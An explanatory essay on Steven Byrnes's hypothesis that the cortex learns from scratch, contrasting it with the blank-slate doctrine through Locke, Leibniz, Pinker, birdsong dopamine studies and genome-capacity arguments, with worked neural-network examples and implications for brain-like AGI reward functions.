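# Learning from Scratch and the Blank Slate: Innate Structure in the Brain and in Brain-Like AGI

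## Background: the blank slate debate, the parts of the brain, and how learning systems are trained

According to the learning-from-scratch hypothesis, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes states it, most of the human brain, including its wrinkled outer sheet, the cortex, at first produces signals of no use to its owner and becomes useful only by learning. A smaller part works from birth and, in his account, supplies pain, hunger and the other drives that train the rest. Byrnes insists that this differs from the old idea that the mind is a blank slate, though the two sound similar. The difference matters for understanding where human desires come from and for predicting what a machine with a similar design would want.

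### White paper and veined marble

People usually trace the blank slate to the English philosopher John Locke, though he compared the mind to paper. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke supposes the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters, without any ideas", and asks how it gets its contents. He answers that they come from experience, which has two branches. Sensation brings in ideas such as yellow, cold and bitter, while reflection, the mind's notice of its own workings, brings in ideas such as doubting and willing.

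Locke spends a whole book attacking innate principles before he compares the mind to white paper. His opponents argued that nature must have stamped certain truths on the soul, such as "Whatsoever is, is", because all mankind agrees to them. Locke replies that not everyone does. Young children have never thought of the maxim, and he thinks it is close to a contradiction to say that a truth is in a mind that has never noticed it. If his opponents say that only the *capacity* to know the maxim is innate, then every truth a person ever learns is innate in the same sense, including sums, and the word no longer distinguishes some truths from others.

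Locke denies innate ideas but accepts innate equipment. He says people reach their knowledge by using their "natural faculties", much as they get the idea of colour by having eyes. He also grants that nature has put into everyone "a desire of happiness and an aversion to misery", and that some things are welcome and others unwelcome from the very first sensations. The picture of the mind as white paper partly hides this. Locke classes these as inclinations of appetite rather than as knowledge.

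The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote a book-length reply to Locke in the form of a dialogue. He hoped Locke would answer, but Locke died at about the time Leibniz finished it. According to Jonathan Bennett, in *Leibniz's New Essays*, the book was published only about half a century after Leibniz's own death. Its best-known image is a block of marble. A sculptor can carve Hercules, or anything else, from a perfectly uniform block. If the veins in a block already trace the outline of Hercules, the sculptor still has to cut and polish it, but the block suits that figure more than others, and Hercules is "in a way innate in it". Leibniz wrote in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (quoted here in Bennett's modernised version) that ideas are innate in people in the same way, as "inclinations, dispositions, tendencies, or natural potentialities".

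Leibniz's main argument concerns necessary truths, those that could not have been otherwise. The senses give us only particular instances, which cannot show that something must always be true. The Greeks and Romans saw night follow day within every twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to conclude that this happens everywhere, because it does not happen near the North Pole. Arithmetic seems to have no such exceptions, so Leibniz infers that its proof must depend on something innate in the mind. He also suspects that Locke has partly conceded the point, since Locke counts reflection as a source of ideas, and to reflect is to attend to what is already within us.

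The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008) notes that Leibniz thought some of the inborn endowment might be procedural, meaning ways of reasoning rather than ready-made thoughts. Locke could accept inborn ways of reasoning, so their remaining disagreement is about whether the innate part favours some particular contents over others. Locke's side prevailed for a long time, and nativism, the view that the mind has innate content, stayed in disrepute until the linguist Noam Chomsky revived it in the twentieth century.

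### What Pinker attacked

The twentieth-century blank slate went well beyond Locke. Pinker (2004), in *Why nature & nurture won't go away*, describes it as a cornerstone of behaviourism in psychology and of social constructionism in the social sciences. He quotes the anthropologist Ashley Montagu, who wrote in 1973 that the human being is "entirely instinctless" apart from an infant's reactions to loud noises and to a sudden loss of support. Part of the blank slate's appeal was moral, because if nothing in the mind is innate, then no mental difference between races or sexes can be innate either. Pinker answers that political equality is a commitment to treat people as individuals and does not require them to be identical at birth.

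Pinker's book *The Blank Slate* (2002) argues against this doctrine and two related ones: the noble savage, the belief that people are naturally good until society spoils them, and the ghost in the machine, the belief that the mind is separate from the body. In his 2006 summary of the book, his central objection to the blank slate is that "blank slates don't do anything." He says nobody sane denies that people learn, but something has to do the learning. His standard example is language. Which language a child speaks depends entirely on what the child hears, and children of any ancestry learn a given language equally fast, but a specifically human capacity enables them to learn one at all.

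This objection applies to Montagu but only partly to Locke, who accepted innate faculties. It shows that something must be innate, but not how much. Pinker's list of innate features is long and includes concepts of lasting objects and causes, a sense of number, an intuitive psychology of other people, and a language instinct. A brain with a powerful learning procedure and none of those concepts would still do something, so it would not be the blank slate he refutes. Pinker has other arguments against a general-purpose cortex, and he and Byrnes disagree on that point.

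Another of his examples concerns wants rather than ideas. People crave sugar and fat because their ancestors lived where both were scarce. The craving persists where both are cheap, and there it leads many people to die early. No one reasons their way into this taste, and experiencing its results does little to remove it. It is much closer to the inborn inclinations Locke accepted than to the innate ideas he attacked.

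### How a network learns

Machine learning has made it possible to say more exactly what "innate" and "learned" might mean. Take about the smallest artificial neural network there is, one that predicts how sweet a berry will be from how red and how soft it is, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

predicted sweetness = (w₁ × redness) + (w₂ × softness)

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the **weights**. They start at random values, say 0.1 and −0.3. Along comes a berry with redness 1 and softness 0.5. The network predicts −0.05, which is nonsense. The berry's actual sweetness is 0.8, so the error is 0.85, and a learning rule now changes each weight:

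new weight = old weight + (learning rate × error × input)

With a learning rate of 0.2, the weights move to 0.27 and −0.215, and the prediction for the same berry rises to about 0.16, which is still poor. Ten such corrections bring the error below 0.05. Training on thousands of different berries pushes the weights towards values that give acceptable predictions for all of them.

The learning rate is a **hyperparameter**, a setting of the learning process that the programmer fixes beforehand. If it is too high, training can make the error grow. At a learning rate of 2, each correction for this berry overshoots so far that the error increases by half. The **architecture**, in the wide sense used here, includes the wiring plan (two inputs feeding one output in this example), the rule for changing weights, and the hyperparameters. Larger networks put many layers of units between input and output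 and may have billions of weights, but they learn in the same way, by repeatedly nudging each weight in the direction that shrinks the error.

In a brain, the weights are usually thought to be the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons. In these terms, Locke's natural faculties look much like an architecture. Leibniz's veins could stand for an architecture that makes some patterns easier to learn than others, or for weights set to useful values before any learning. Neither man had any reason to distinguish architecture from weights, but modern disputes about the cortex depend largely on that distinction.

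A trained model's weights are far harder to understand than the procedure that produced them. In a talk to the AI research group EleutherAI, Byrnes pointed out that many of his listeners could program an image classifier, but almost nobody could fully explain from its hundred million weights how it tells one dog breed from another.

### Prediction and reward

The berry network learns to predict. It eventually receives the right answer for every berry, and the error shows which way to adjust the network and by how much. Much of what brains learn seems to fit this pattern. For example, a child who expects a dropped ball to stop when it lands sees it bounce, and is less surprised the next time.

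In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards without being told the right choice. Suppose a second network has to choose whether to eat each berry or leave it. After each choice it gets a single number: +1 if it ate a sweet berry, −1 if it ate a bitter one, and 0 if it left the berry alone. The rule that turns the situation into a number is the **reward function**. The learning rule makes an action more likely in similar situations when a good number follows it, and less likely when a bad one does. Because the number gives no information about the action not taken, the network has to try both actions. If it always leaves the berries, it will never learn that eating sweet ones earns +1.

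If the signs are swapped, so that bitter berries earn +1 and sweet ones −1, the same architecture and learning rule, trained on the same berries, produce an eater of bitter berries. Byrnes makes the same point with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It gets very good at winning when it is rewarded for winning, and he implies that it would learn to lose if it were rewarded for losing.

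In *model-based* reinforcement learning, a system learns a **world-model**, a set of expectations about what leads to what, and uses it to judge possible actions by their likely results before acting. Rewards shape which results it pursues. In Byrnes's everyday examples, a person can foresee that going to the shop would let them buy a candy bar, and someone who has burned a finger on a hot stove finds even the thought of touching it again a little unpleasant.

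He thinks the brain runs some version of this, and he calls the claim uncontroversial. It probably is at the level of the candy bar and stove examples. But he admits that the category is "a very big tent". It includes many quite different programs, so placing the brain in it does little to narrow down which version the brain runs.

### Seven parts of the brain

Only a rough map is necessary. The jobs in the right-hand column are the textbook ones.

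| Part | Where it lies | What it is known for |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The folded outer layer of the two hemispheres | Perception, language, planning, voluntary movement |
| Striatum | Deep inside each hemisphere, beneath the cortex | Choosing actions, forming habits, learning from reward |
| Cerebellum | At the back of the head, below the hemispheres | Timing and coordination of movement |
| Hippocampus | On the inner side of each temporal lobe, roughly level with the ear | Forming new memories of events and places |
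| Amygdala | Just in front of the hippocampus | Fear and other emotional learning |
| Hypothalamus | At the base of the brain, above the pituitary gland | Hunger, thirst, body temperature, hormones, sexual behaviour |
| Brainstem | The stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord | Breathing, heart rate, reflexes |

According to Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), the cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the human brain by volume, and the cerebellum about another 10%. The hypothalamus and brainstem are part of the remainder. Byrnes uses "cortex" broadly, to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, and he assigns another part of the amygdala to the striatum. The brainstem has its own circuits for vision and movement, separate from those in the cortex, so an animal's reaction to something it sees does not prove that its cortex was involved.

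### Byrnes and brain-like AGI

Byrnes came to neuroscience from physics. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Steven Byrnes*, he has a physics doctorate from Berkeley and worked as a physicist in universities and industry. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute. His main statement of the theory is a series of online posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He first published it in early 2022 and published a substantially revised edition in January 2026.

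Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with something like the full range of human ability. Byrnes defines brain-like AGI as a hypothetical AGI that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's, not a neuron-by-neuron copy. He observes that people can live independently with one cortical hemisphere or without a cerebellum, and that no one will need to work out how the brainstem organises vomiting before building such a machine. For him, the system's most important feature is that it does model-based reinforcement learning. He distinguishes it from today's large language models, which in his view owe most of their ability to imitating human text. His warnings about brain-like AGI therefore do not automatically apply to those models, and good behaviour in a chatbot does not reassure him about brain-like AGI.

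A brain-like AGI would need a reward function, which its programmers could write however they liked. The human reward function came from evolution. Byrnes writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that it includes items such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good", and that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes from it directly or indirectly. He adds that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, would play random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

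That makes a reward function necessary, but it does not explain how a few inborn likes and dislikes turn into a wish to be a good cellist or to see a particular law repealed. No genome contains the concept of a cello. Locke left the same gap when he accepted that everyone has an innate desire for happiness but left each person's life to determine what happiness consists in. It remains to be explained where a learner's values come from if the learner is innate but what it learns is not.

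## What "learning from scratch" means and how it differs from a blank slate

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes defines a brain region as learning from scratch if its signals are initially no more likely than chance to help the animal survive and reproduce, and improve only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Such a region can still be very complicated, owe most of its design to the genome, and learn fast.

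Byrnes offers two ways to picture learning from scratch. For readers who know machine learning, he compares the cortex to a network whose weights start at random values, like the berry network that began by predicting a sweetness of −0.05. For neuroscientists, he compares it to a memory. Recalling past events is very useful, but a creature with no past has nothing to recall, so its memory system must store something before it can help. He proposes that the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum are memories, though some are very special ones that can find interlocking patterns and query themselves. A blank flash drive also learns from scratch by his definition, but it has almost nothing built in except the means to store data and may have little else in common with the cortex.

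One reader objected in the comments that calling the cortex a memory with a learning algorithm understates what it does. The reader thought the cortex generates its own patterns of activity from the beginning. These patterns are nonsense at first, but their form already reflects some expectations, such as that causes mostly act on things nearby in space and time. Byrnes saw little to disagree with, since a memory can have a good deal of structure before it stores anything.

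### What an empty learner can inherit

According to Byrnes, the genome can give a region that learns from scratch its learning rule, which changes connections in response to what happens, and a second rule that computes an output from the current input and the stored weights. It can also provide a wiring plan for the region's parts and for its links to the rest of the brain. It can set the hyperparameters too, which may differ from place to place, change with age (as in the sensitive periods when a young brain learns certain things most easily), or shift from moment to moment under the influence of chemicals such as acetylcholine. All of this can be complex. Byrnes writes that the cortex would still learn from scratch even if 50,000 parts of it ran 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms, though he doubts that they do.

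A small image-processing network shows how much a wiring plan can assume. The network takes a grey image 28 pixels wide and 28 high and turns it into a grid of 26 × 26 output numbers. In a fully connected design, every output has a separate weight for every pixel:

(28 × 28) × (26 × 26) = 784 × 676 = 529,984 weights

This ignores biases, the constants that programmers usually add to the outputs. The other design, a convolution, slides a single 3 × 3 filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the nine pixels underneath by the same nine weights and adds up the results. A filter three pixels wide fits at 26 positions in a row of 28 pixels, so the output grid is 26 × 26.

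Choosing the convolution builds in two strong assumptions about images before training begins: each output depends only on neighbouring pixels, and a pattern counts in the same way wherever it appears. Written out as a fully connected network, the convolution would have 523,900 weights fixed at zero, and the remaining 6,084 would all have to share nine values. If the training images contain vertical strokes only in the top left corner, a fully connected network learns nothing about vertical strokes in the bottom right, whereas the convolution learns about both at once. Machine learning researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias.

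The filter's nine weights still start out random. Suppose its rows are (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) and (−0.1, 0.6, −0.3), with white pixels counting as 1 and black as 0. The filter outputs 0.5 for an all-white patch and also for a patch with a vertical edge, white in the left column and black elsewhere. Training might move each row towards (−1, 0, 1). With those values, the same two patches would give 0 and −3, so the filter could detect the edge. It couldn't do this before training, and by Byrnes's definition the convolution learns from scratch, as the fully connected network does. If a programmer had set the edge-detecting values beforehand, the filter would have been useful from the first image. Evolutionary pretraining is the view that evolution did something like this for the cortex.

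Nearly everything about the convolution except nine numbers is fixed in advance, so it is not a blank slate. It resembles Leibniz's veined marble, except that its fixed structure favours a broad class of patterns, those that are local and repeated, rather than one particular figure.

### Older versions of the distinction

A group of developmental researchers drew nearly the same line in the 1990s. Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996), in *Rethinking Innateness*, complained that people who call a behaviour innate often think they have explained it. They proposed asking how the genes constrain the outcome, and they distinguished constraints on representations, on architecture and on timing. In a later summary, Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998), in *Innateness and Emergentism*, matched each level to brains and to artificial networks:

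| What is innate | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | The fine pattern of synapses in the cortex | The weights |
| Architecture | Types of neuron, layers within a region, pathways between regions | Learning algorithm, learning rate, number of layers, links between subnetworks |
| Timing | When cells divide, and when synapses grow or disappear | The order of the training data, learning rates that change during training |

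Elman and colleagues use the word "knowledge" only for representations. A child's brain architecture and developmental timing may favour certain knowledge so strongly that almost every child acquires it, but it still has to be acquired. Bates and colleagues compare this to a soap bubble, which is round because a sphere has the least surface for its volume, not because the soap or the water contains a plan of a sphere.

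Their main human example is language. In more than 95% of adults, speech production depends mostly on the left hemisphere, and damage to certain sites there can cause permanent loss of speech. Infants with similar injuries do not grow up with the same loss, which counts against the idea of an innate language organ. Those with damage to the left temporal lobe are slower than other children to start producing words and grammar, but the difference disappears by the age of seven. Bates and colleagues suggest that this region is initially good at extracting fine perceptual detail, which is why it usually comes to handle language, and that other regions can take over. If that is right, the brain inherits a bias in how the region computes, and the representations for language develop later.

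Elman and colleagues reject the blank slate and point out that every neural network model has some prior constraints. They also reject innate representations, at least for higher-level knowledge, because they think research on brain development makes innate wiring of individual cortical synapses very unlikely. They expected disagreement on this, and they quote one of their opponents, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argued in 1994 that infants have initial knowledge of objects and that "learning and processing do not appear to shape it". A cortex that learns from scratch could not contain such knowledge.

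Byrnes goes further than *Rethinking Innateness*, which denies innate *knowledge* of the higher sort. He claims that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum produce no useful output at all before learning. His account also needs a reward function, which has no separate place in the book's three levels. One of the book's models comes close to supplying one. To explain how a chick becomes attached to a particular object, the model combines a learning network, which represents the cortex, with a crude innate system beneath it that biases what the network learns about.

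The philosopher Cameron Buckner reaches a similar position in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2024). He defends moderate empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience but the mind has general-purpose faculties for extracting it, such as memory, imagination and attention. He finds versions of this view in Locke and other classic empiricists, and argues that engineers make progress when they build counterparts of these faculties into neural networks. An innate faculty of attention is part of the architecture in the sense used here, so a cortex that learns from scratch is compatible with Buckner's view.

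### Birdsong, where nature employs a learner

Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to equate learning from scratch with the nurture side of the nature-nurture debate. One reason is that he attributes much innate behaviour to the hypothalamus and brainstem. The other is that an animal can learn from scratch without learning from its surroundings. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can distinguish a good song from a bad one but has no instructions for singing. The bird tries out sounds, the brainstem scores them, and a learning algorithm keeps what scores well. Every bird of the species would end up with much the same song, and people would rightly call the song innate, although each bird had learned it by trial and error.

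He calls this a made-up example, and real songbirds are more complicated. A young male zebra finch usually memorises an adult tutor's song by about 35 days of age, then practises for weeks and settles on a fixed song at around 90 days. Much of the standard the finch practises against therefore comes from another bird. The innate part may be little more than an instinct to copy one's elders, as an essay in *Asterisk* describes it.

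Some of the standard seems to be innate, however. Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016), in *Mind the gap*, studied zebra finches raised by Bengalese finch foster parents. The young birds learned the syllables of Bengalese finch song but spaced them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song, which they had not learned from their foster parents. The researchers also found neurons in the auditory cortex that register these gaps, and during the learning period these neurons responded selectively to zebra finch song. This fits slightly awkwardly with Byrnes's view that the cortex contains nothing useful before it learns. He could answer that a preference for certain time intervals is closer to a hyperparameter than to a learned template, but he would still need to explain the neurons' selectivity.

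A bird can learn from a standard, whatever its origin, only if its brain compares each attempt with that standard and sends the result to the circuits that control singing. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) looked for that signal in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*. They recorded from 125 neurons in 26 adult zebra finches, in a part of the midbrain where many neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from food and other rewards. While a bird sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over one chosen syllable, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. The computer did this at random, on a little under half of the syllable's renditions.

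Seventeen of the neurons responded to the apparent mistakes. Their firing rate fell by 75% on average, beginning about 58 milliseconds after the distortion started. When the syllable was not distorted, the same neurons fired 77% more than usual at the point where the distortion would have come. Dopamine neurons respond similarly when an animal gets less or more food than it expected. In another test, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. The birds had more reason to expect distortion in the first syllable, and when it was undistorted, firing rose by 67%, compared with 22% for the second.

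To test whether the neurons were simply reacting to an unpleasant noise, Gadagkar and colleagues played recordings of the bird's own song, with and without the distortion, while the bird was silent. The neurons' activity did not differ between the two. The distortion registered as an error only when it resulted from the bird's own singing. In four other birds, the team distorted a syllable only if its pitch was too low, or only if it was too high, and the birds shifted their pitch away from the distorted range.

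The wiring that carries an error signal matters as much as the signal itself. Gadagkar and colleagues identified 14 neurons that project to Area X, a region that birds need for learning song, and 13 of them carried the error signal. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018) reports that neurons projecting to Area X make up less than 15% of the dopamine neurons in that part of the midbrain, and that most of the others carry no information about singing errors. It also found that bursts of noise could make birds favour a place, even though birds change their songs to avoid such noise. Whether an outcome counts as good therefore depends on which learning system receives the signal, and the pathway that delivers it looks like part of the innate wiring plan.

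These experiments used adult birds and artificial mistakes. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) followed six young males between 61 and 100 days old as they practised, and measured dopamine in Area X. For all 25 syllables tracked, dopamine was higher after renditions that came unusually close (compared with the bird's 11 previous attempts) to its eventual adult version than after renditions that strayed from it. Over the next several hundred renditions, the song tended to shift toward the variations that had been followed by high dopamine. When a young bird was working a new element of the tutor's syllable into its own, dopamine was higher after renditions that included the element than after those that didn't. The study is correlational, but other researchers have artificially triggered dopamine release after high-pitched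 renditions and found that birds raised their pitch.

These studies make a good case that finches learn a skill by trial and error from an internal standard. They do not establish where the standard is or how the bird applies it. Gadagkar and colleagues say that nobody knows how the circuits upstream of the dopamine neurons compute the error, and they name regions of the auditory cortex as likely contributors. In Byrnes's imaginary bird, the mechanism that evaluates song is in the brainstem. In real finches, part of that mechanism may be learned, so the finch is a better example of an internal standard training a skill than of a purely innate standard doing so.

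### Change without a learning algorithm

Popular books use "brain plasticity" to mean something like the brain's ability to adapt, but neuroscientists use it to mean any lasting change that a biochemical trigger produces, often in synapses. Byrnes compares a plastic brain to a program with variables that can change, which is true of almost any program. For example, a video game updates variables for a player's health and inventory without learning to play.

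His clearest case is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that in effect tallies the fights a mouse has won and makes it more aggressive as the count rises. A similar circuit in rats raises the appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. Both circuits change with experience, but they already do something sensible before any experience. A neuroscientist who sees a synapse strengthen cannot tell from that alone whether it belongs to a tally or to a learning algorithm, because the chemistry may be identical.

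Byrnes suggests some rules of thumb for distinguishing a learning algorithm from a circuit like the fight counter. A learning algorithm may have thousands or millions of adjustable variables, while the fight counter may have only one. A bigger learning algorithm would probably perform better after training, but it is hard to say what a bigger fight counter would be. The number of variables alone is a poor guide, because the convolution has only nine adjustable weights and the berry network has two, and both learn from scratch.

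A harder case is the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that turns the eyes towards a flash or a noise. It has to keep its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned. If the animal wears prism glasses that shift the visual scene, the maps gradually correct themselves. Byrnes guesses that the system might adjust about eight numbers, probably by using the error left over after each eye movement, much like the rule that trained the berry network. The definition of learning from scratch is a better test than how many numbers the system adjusts. If the colliculus points the eyes roughly the right way before any correction, it does not learn from scratch, even if it fine-tunes itself afterwards. Byrnes accepts that there is a grey area in principle, but says that the examples he comes across all fall clearly on one side or the other.

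### When does a brain start?

A programmer fills a network with random numbers and then starts training it. Brains have no such moment of initialisation, as another reader with a good knowledge of neuroscience pointed out under Byrnes's post. This reader asked whether the brain counts as initialised when the embryo's neural tube forms, when the first synapses appear, when the brain has finished pruning its surplus connections, at birth, or "After college graduation?" Signals run through the brain while it is still growing and affect which connections survive, so setup and learning happen at the same time. Quartz and Sejnowski go further. According to a commentary on their paper *The Neural Basis of Cognitive Development* (1997), they hold that general-purpose learning generates the specialised structure of the cortex.

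Byrnes replied by imagining that someone eventually writes a program that does the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, and asking whether that program might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm. Code has a definite start, so the question makes sense even if nobody can name the moment when a brain begins.

The critic conceded that a program that learned from scratch could conceivably end up working much like a brain, though it would probably get there by another route and might take longer without the shortcuts that evolution provided. It might also lack some quirks of the cortex, perhaps harmlessly. Byrnes answered that he meant something stronger, a program that would work on the same principles as the cortex, need no more data, and make the same sorts of mistakes. The critic agreed that such a design was possible and was willing to suppose, for the mind in the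 abstract, that all the genetic information might go into the learning rule and architecture, but remained unconvinced that this was true of the actual brain. The critic added that Byrnes could not argue from an abstract design without first showing that it can do what people do and then matching its parts to the brain, and that he had skipped this step.

That seems fair. Byrnes's test makes the hypothesis clear without giving anyone a way to check it now, since nobody has written the program.

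The critic also questions whether the distinction between weights and architecture means anything. A learning rule could begin by setting all the weights to the values appropriate for an adult brain, so weights that started out random would immediately become useful. More realistically, a fully connected network could become a convolution by setting most of its connections to zero. The critic therefore asks why anyone should insist that the initial weights contain nothing.

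Byrnes describes a learning algorithm as changing the brain "in a situation-dependent way", which resolves the first example. A step that installs the same adult values whatever the animal encounters is delayed construction, and a circuit that relied on it would not have learned anything. The second example is a weaker objection than it seems. One can describe the convolution's 523,900 zeros as architecture or as well-chosen weights, but its output is useless either way until the nine remaining numbers have been learned from images. The definition concerns the output, so it applies even where the line between wiring and weights is arbitrary. However, it can't be used to classify every step of a growing brain as either learning or construction. A gene may start a connection that early activity then strengthens, and the definition gives no rule for deciding how much each contributed.

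Learning from scratch can also begin before birth. Byrnes often writes that the cortex is useless at birth, but he admits in a footnote that this is an oversimplification. A fetus can already learn from sounds, from the state of its own body and from its movements, and perhaps from waves of activity that the retina produces by itself. A newborn with a useful cortical skill would therefore not refute him. This makes his claim harder to refute, because a critic would also have to rule out everything that might have taught the skill in the womb. And if the genome arranges for the retina to produce activity that the cortex learns from, the result is learned from scratch but also innate in the everyday sense, much like the song of Byrnes's imaginary bird.

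## How much brain wiring the genome can specify

If evolution gave the cortex useful starting weights, the genome must carry them in some form. The genome is far too small to list them one by one, but this does not prove that the cortex starts without useful weights.

### Six billion bits for a hundred trillion synapses

Each position in the genome holds one of four bases, so it can store two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions:

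3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

The information in the genome would roughly fill a compact disc, according to *Lost in translation*. This is a generous estimate of how much is available to specify the brain's wiring, because it assumes that every position in the genome matters to the brain and leaves nothing for the rest of the body.

An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the count given in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), and roughly 100 trillion synapses. Naming the target of one synapse means picking one neuron out of 86 billion, which takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. A full list of targets would need

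10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

This list is 600,000 times what the genome can hold. If each neuron could connect only to 10,000 neighbours, naming a target would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long. Recording the strength of each synapse would make it even longer. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, the neuroscientist Alexei Koulakov gives a figure of 280 terabytes for the cortex alone, about 400,000 times the capacity of the genome.

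A genome has enough room to specify every connection in a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair takes 302 × 302 = 91,204 bits. Its genome can store about 200 million bits, enough for two thousand such tables, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

So a human genome cannot list the brain's connections, but it can contain rules, and a short rule can produce a very large structure. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size, and the convolution described earlier needed only nine numbers to specify 6,084 connections. The limit applies to detail that has no shorter description. Evolution also doesn't need to reproduce one exact wiring diagram, since many different ones might do the same job. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*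 (2024) reaches the usual conclusion that brain development follows orderly rules rather than a look-up table.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives an example of a short instruction that specifies a large network: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays Go as well as possible. The resulting network may have millions of weights, but the way to carry out the instruction is to learn them. The arithmetic is therefore equally compatible with a genome that holds good starting weights in compressed form and one that holds a learning algorithm and no useful weights.

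### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate. He starts with how little data young animals get. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to collect as many, and most of what children see comes without labels. Zador doubts that learning from unlabelled experience would be enough, even if nature has found a much better way to do it. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species digs the burrow of its biological parents.

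Natural selection should favour abilities that are present at birth. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and a rival that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they end up equally good, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it leads to a better final result, or when the world changes too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. A fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

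Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain a "genomic bottleneck", and he thinks it may be useful. A network with too many free parameters can fit its training examples perfectly and then fail on new ones. A small genome limits how much wiring evolution can specify, which may act like a limit on parameters and favour wiring rules that work in many situations.

Zador is arguing against the idea of a general-purpose learner "ready to learn anything", which is not quite what Byrnes proposes. Some of Zador's remarks fit learning from scratch well. He says that the genome encodes wiring rules and not behaviours or representations directly, and he notes that visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, which suggests one circuit that suits many tasks. He also cites place cells in the hippocampus, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Rat pups form these cells the first time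 they explore outside the nest, but each rat has to learn its own map. Zador and Byrnes disagree about the strengths of connections. Zador counts these among the things the genome specifies, and a cortex with usefully specified strengths would not be learning from scratch.

### Growing a large network from a small one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) tested whether a network's weights could be compressed that much and still be useful. They used a small network, representing the genome, to generate the weights of a large one, representing the brain.

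Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. In the version that recognises handwritten digits, each label is ten bits long, and an input pixel's label gives its row and column. The small network, or generator, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair fills in the whole weight matrix. Because nearby pixels have similar labels, the generator can learn rules such as "connect strongly to this patch of the image" without storing each connection.

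Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The large network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task, using 10,000 images in the digit experiment.
2. The generator trains to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as its small size allows.
3. The generator's approximation becomes the large network's new starting weights, and the cycle repeats, 500 times for the digits.

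The measure of success is the large network's performance with generated weights and no further training. The digit network has 636,010 parameters and one generator has 1,973, a 322-fold compression.

| Task | Compression | Random weights | Generated weights, untrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322× | 10% correct | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038× | 10% | 79% | 98% |
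| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92× | 10% | 76% | 89% |
| *BeamRider*, a shooting game | 492× | About half the trained score | Close to the trained score | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9× | No forward movement | Close to the trained level | – |

In *BeamRider*, performance stayed excellent up to a compression of about 3,500-fold.

These results show that a compact description can encode a working skill. If each of the 1,973 parameters used 32 bits, the digit generator would occupy about 63,000 bits, or roughly one part in 100,000 of the human genome. The genome has room for many descriptions of this size. The capacity argument therefore does not rule out evolutionary pretraining, at least for some skills in some patches of cortex.

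It is less clear that the method could generate a whole cortex. The labels for the large network's neurons lengthen only slowly as the network grows, and 37 binary digits would be enough to distinguish 86 billion neurons. A generator could therefore be small enough to fit in the genome, but nobody knows whether one that small could produce useful weights for a network of that size. Koulakov says that current technology cannot match the 400,000-fold compression that the cortex would require.

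Shuvaev and colleagues were surprised to find that, on the photographs, the generated networks started further along the learning curve than random ones, but then followed the same curve and learned no faster. Results on new tasks were mixed. Weights generated for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothing, apparently because the network first had to unlearn the digits. Weights generated for the photographs helped with house numbers, but the benefit came from the lower layers, which detect general features of images. When the generator supplied only the last two layers, learning was slower than from a random start.

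The best evidence that compression can improve a solution came from the simulated cheetah. Networks trained from random weights often found odd ways of moving forward, such as tumbling or gliding upside down, while the compressed ones ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed cheetahs did badly at first but adapted much faster than fully trained, uncompressed ones. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) suggests more generally that compression filters out bizarre errors because they are unlikely to survive in a compact description. The cheetah result comes from only one simulated animal and less than fivefold compression, far less than the genome would need to encode the brain's wiring. The same survey describes a later version of the algorithm in which the generator supplies a range of probable strengths for each connection, so two networks grown from the same genome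 would differ.

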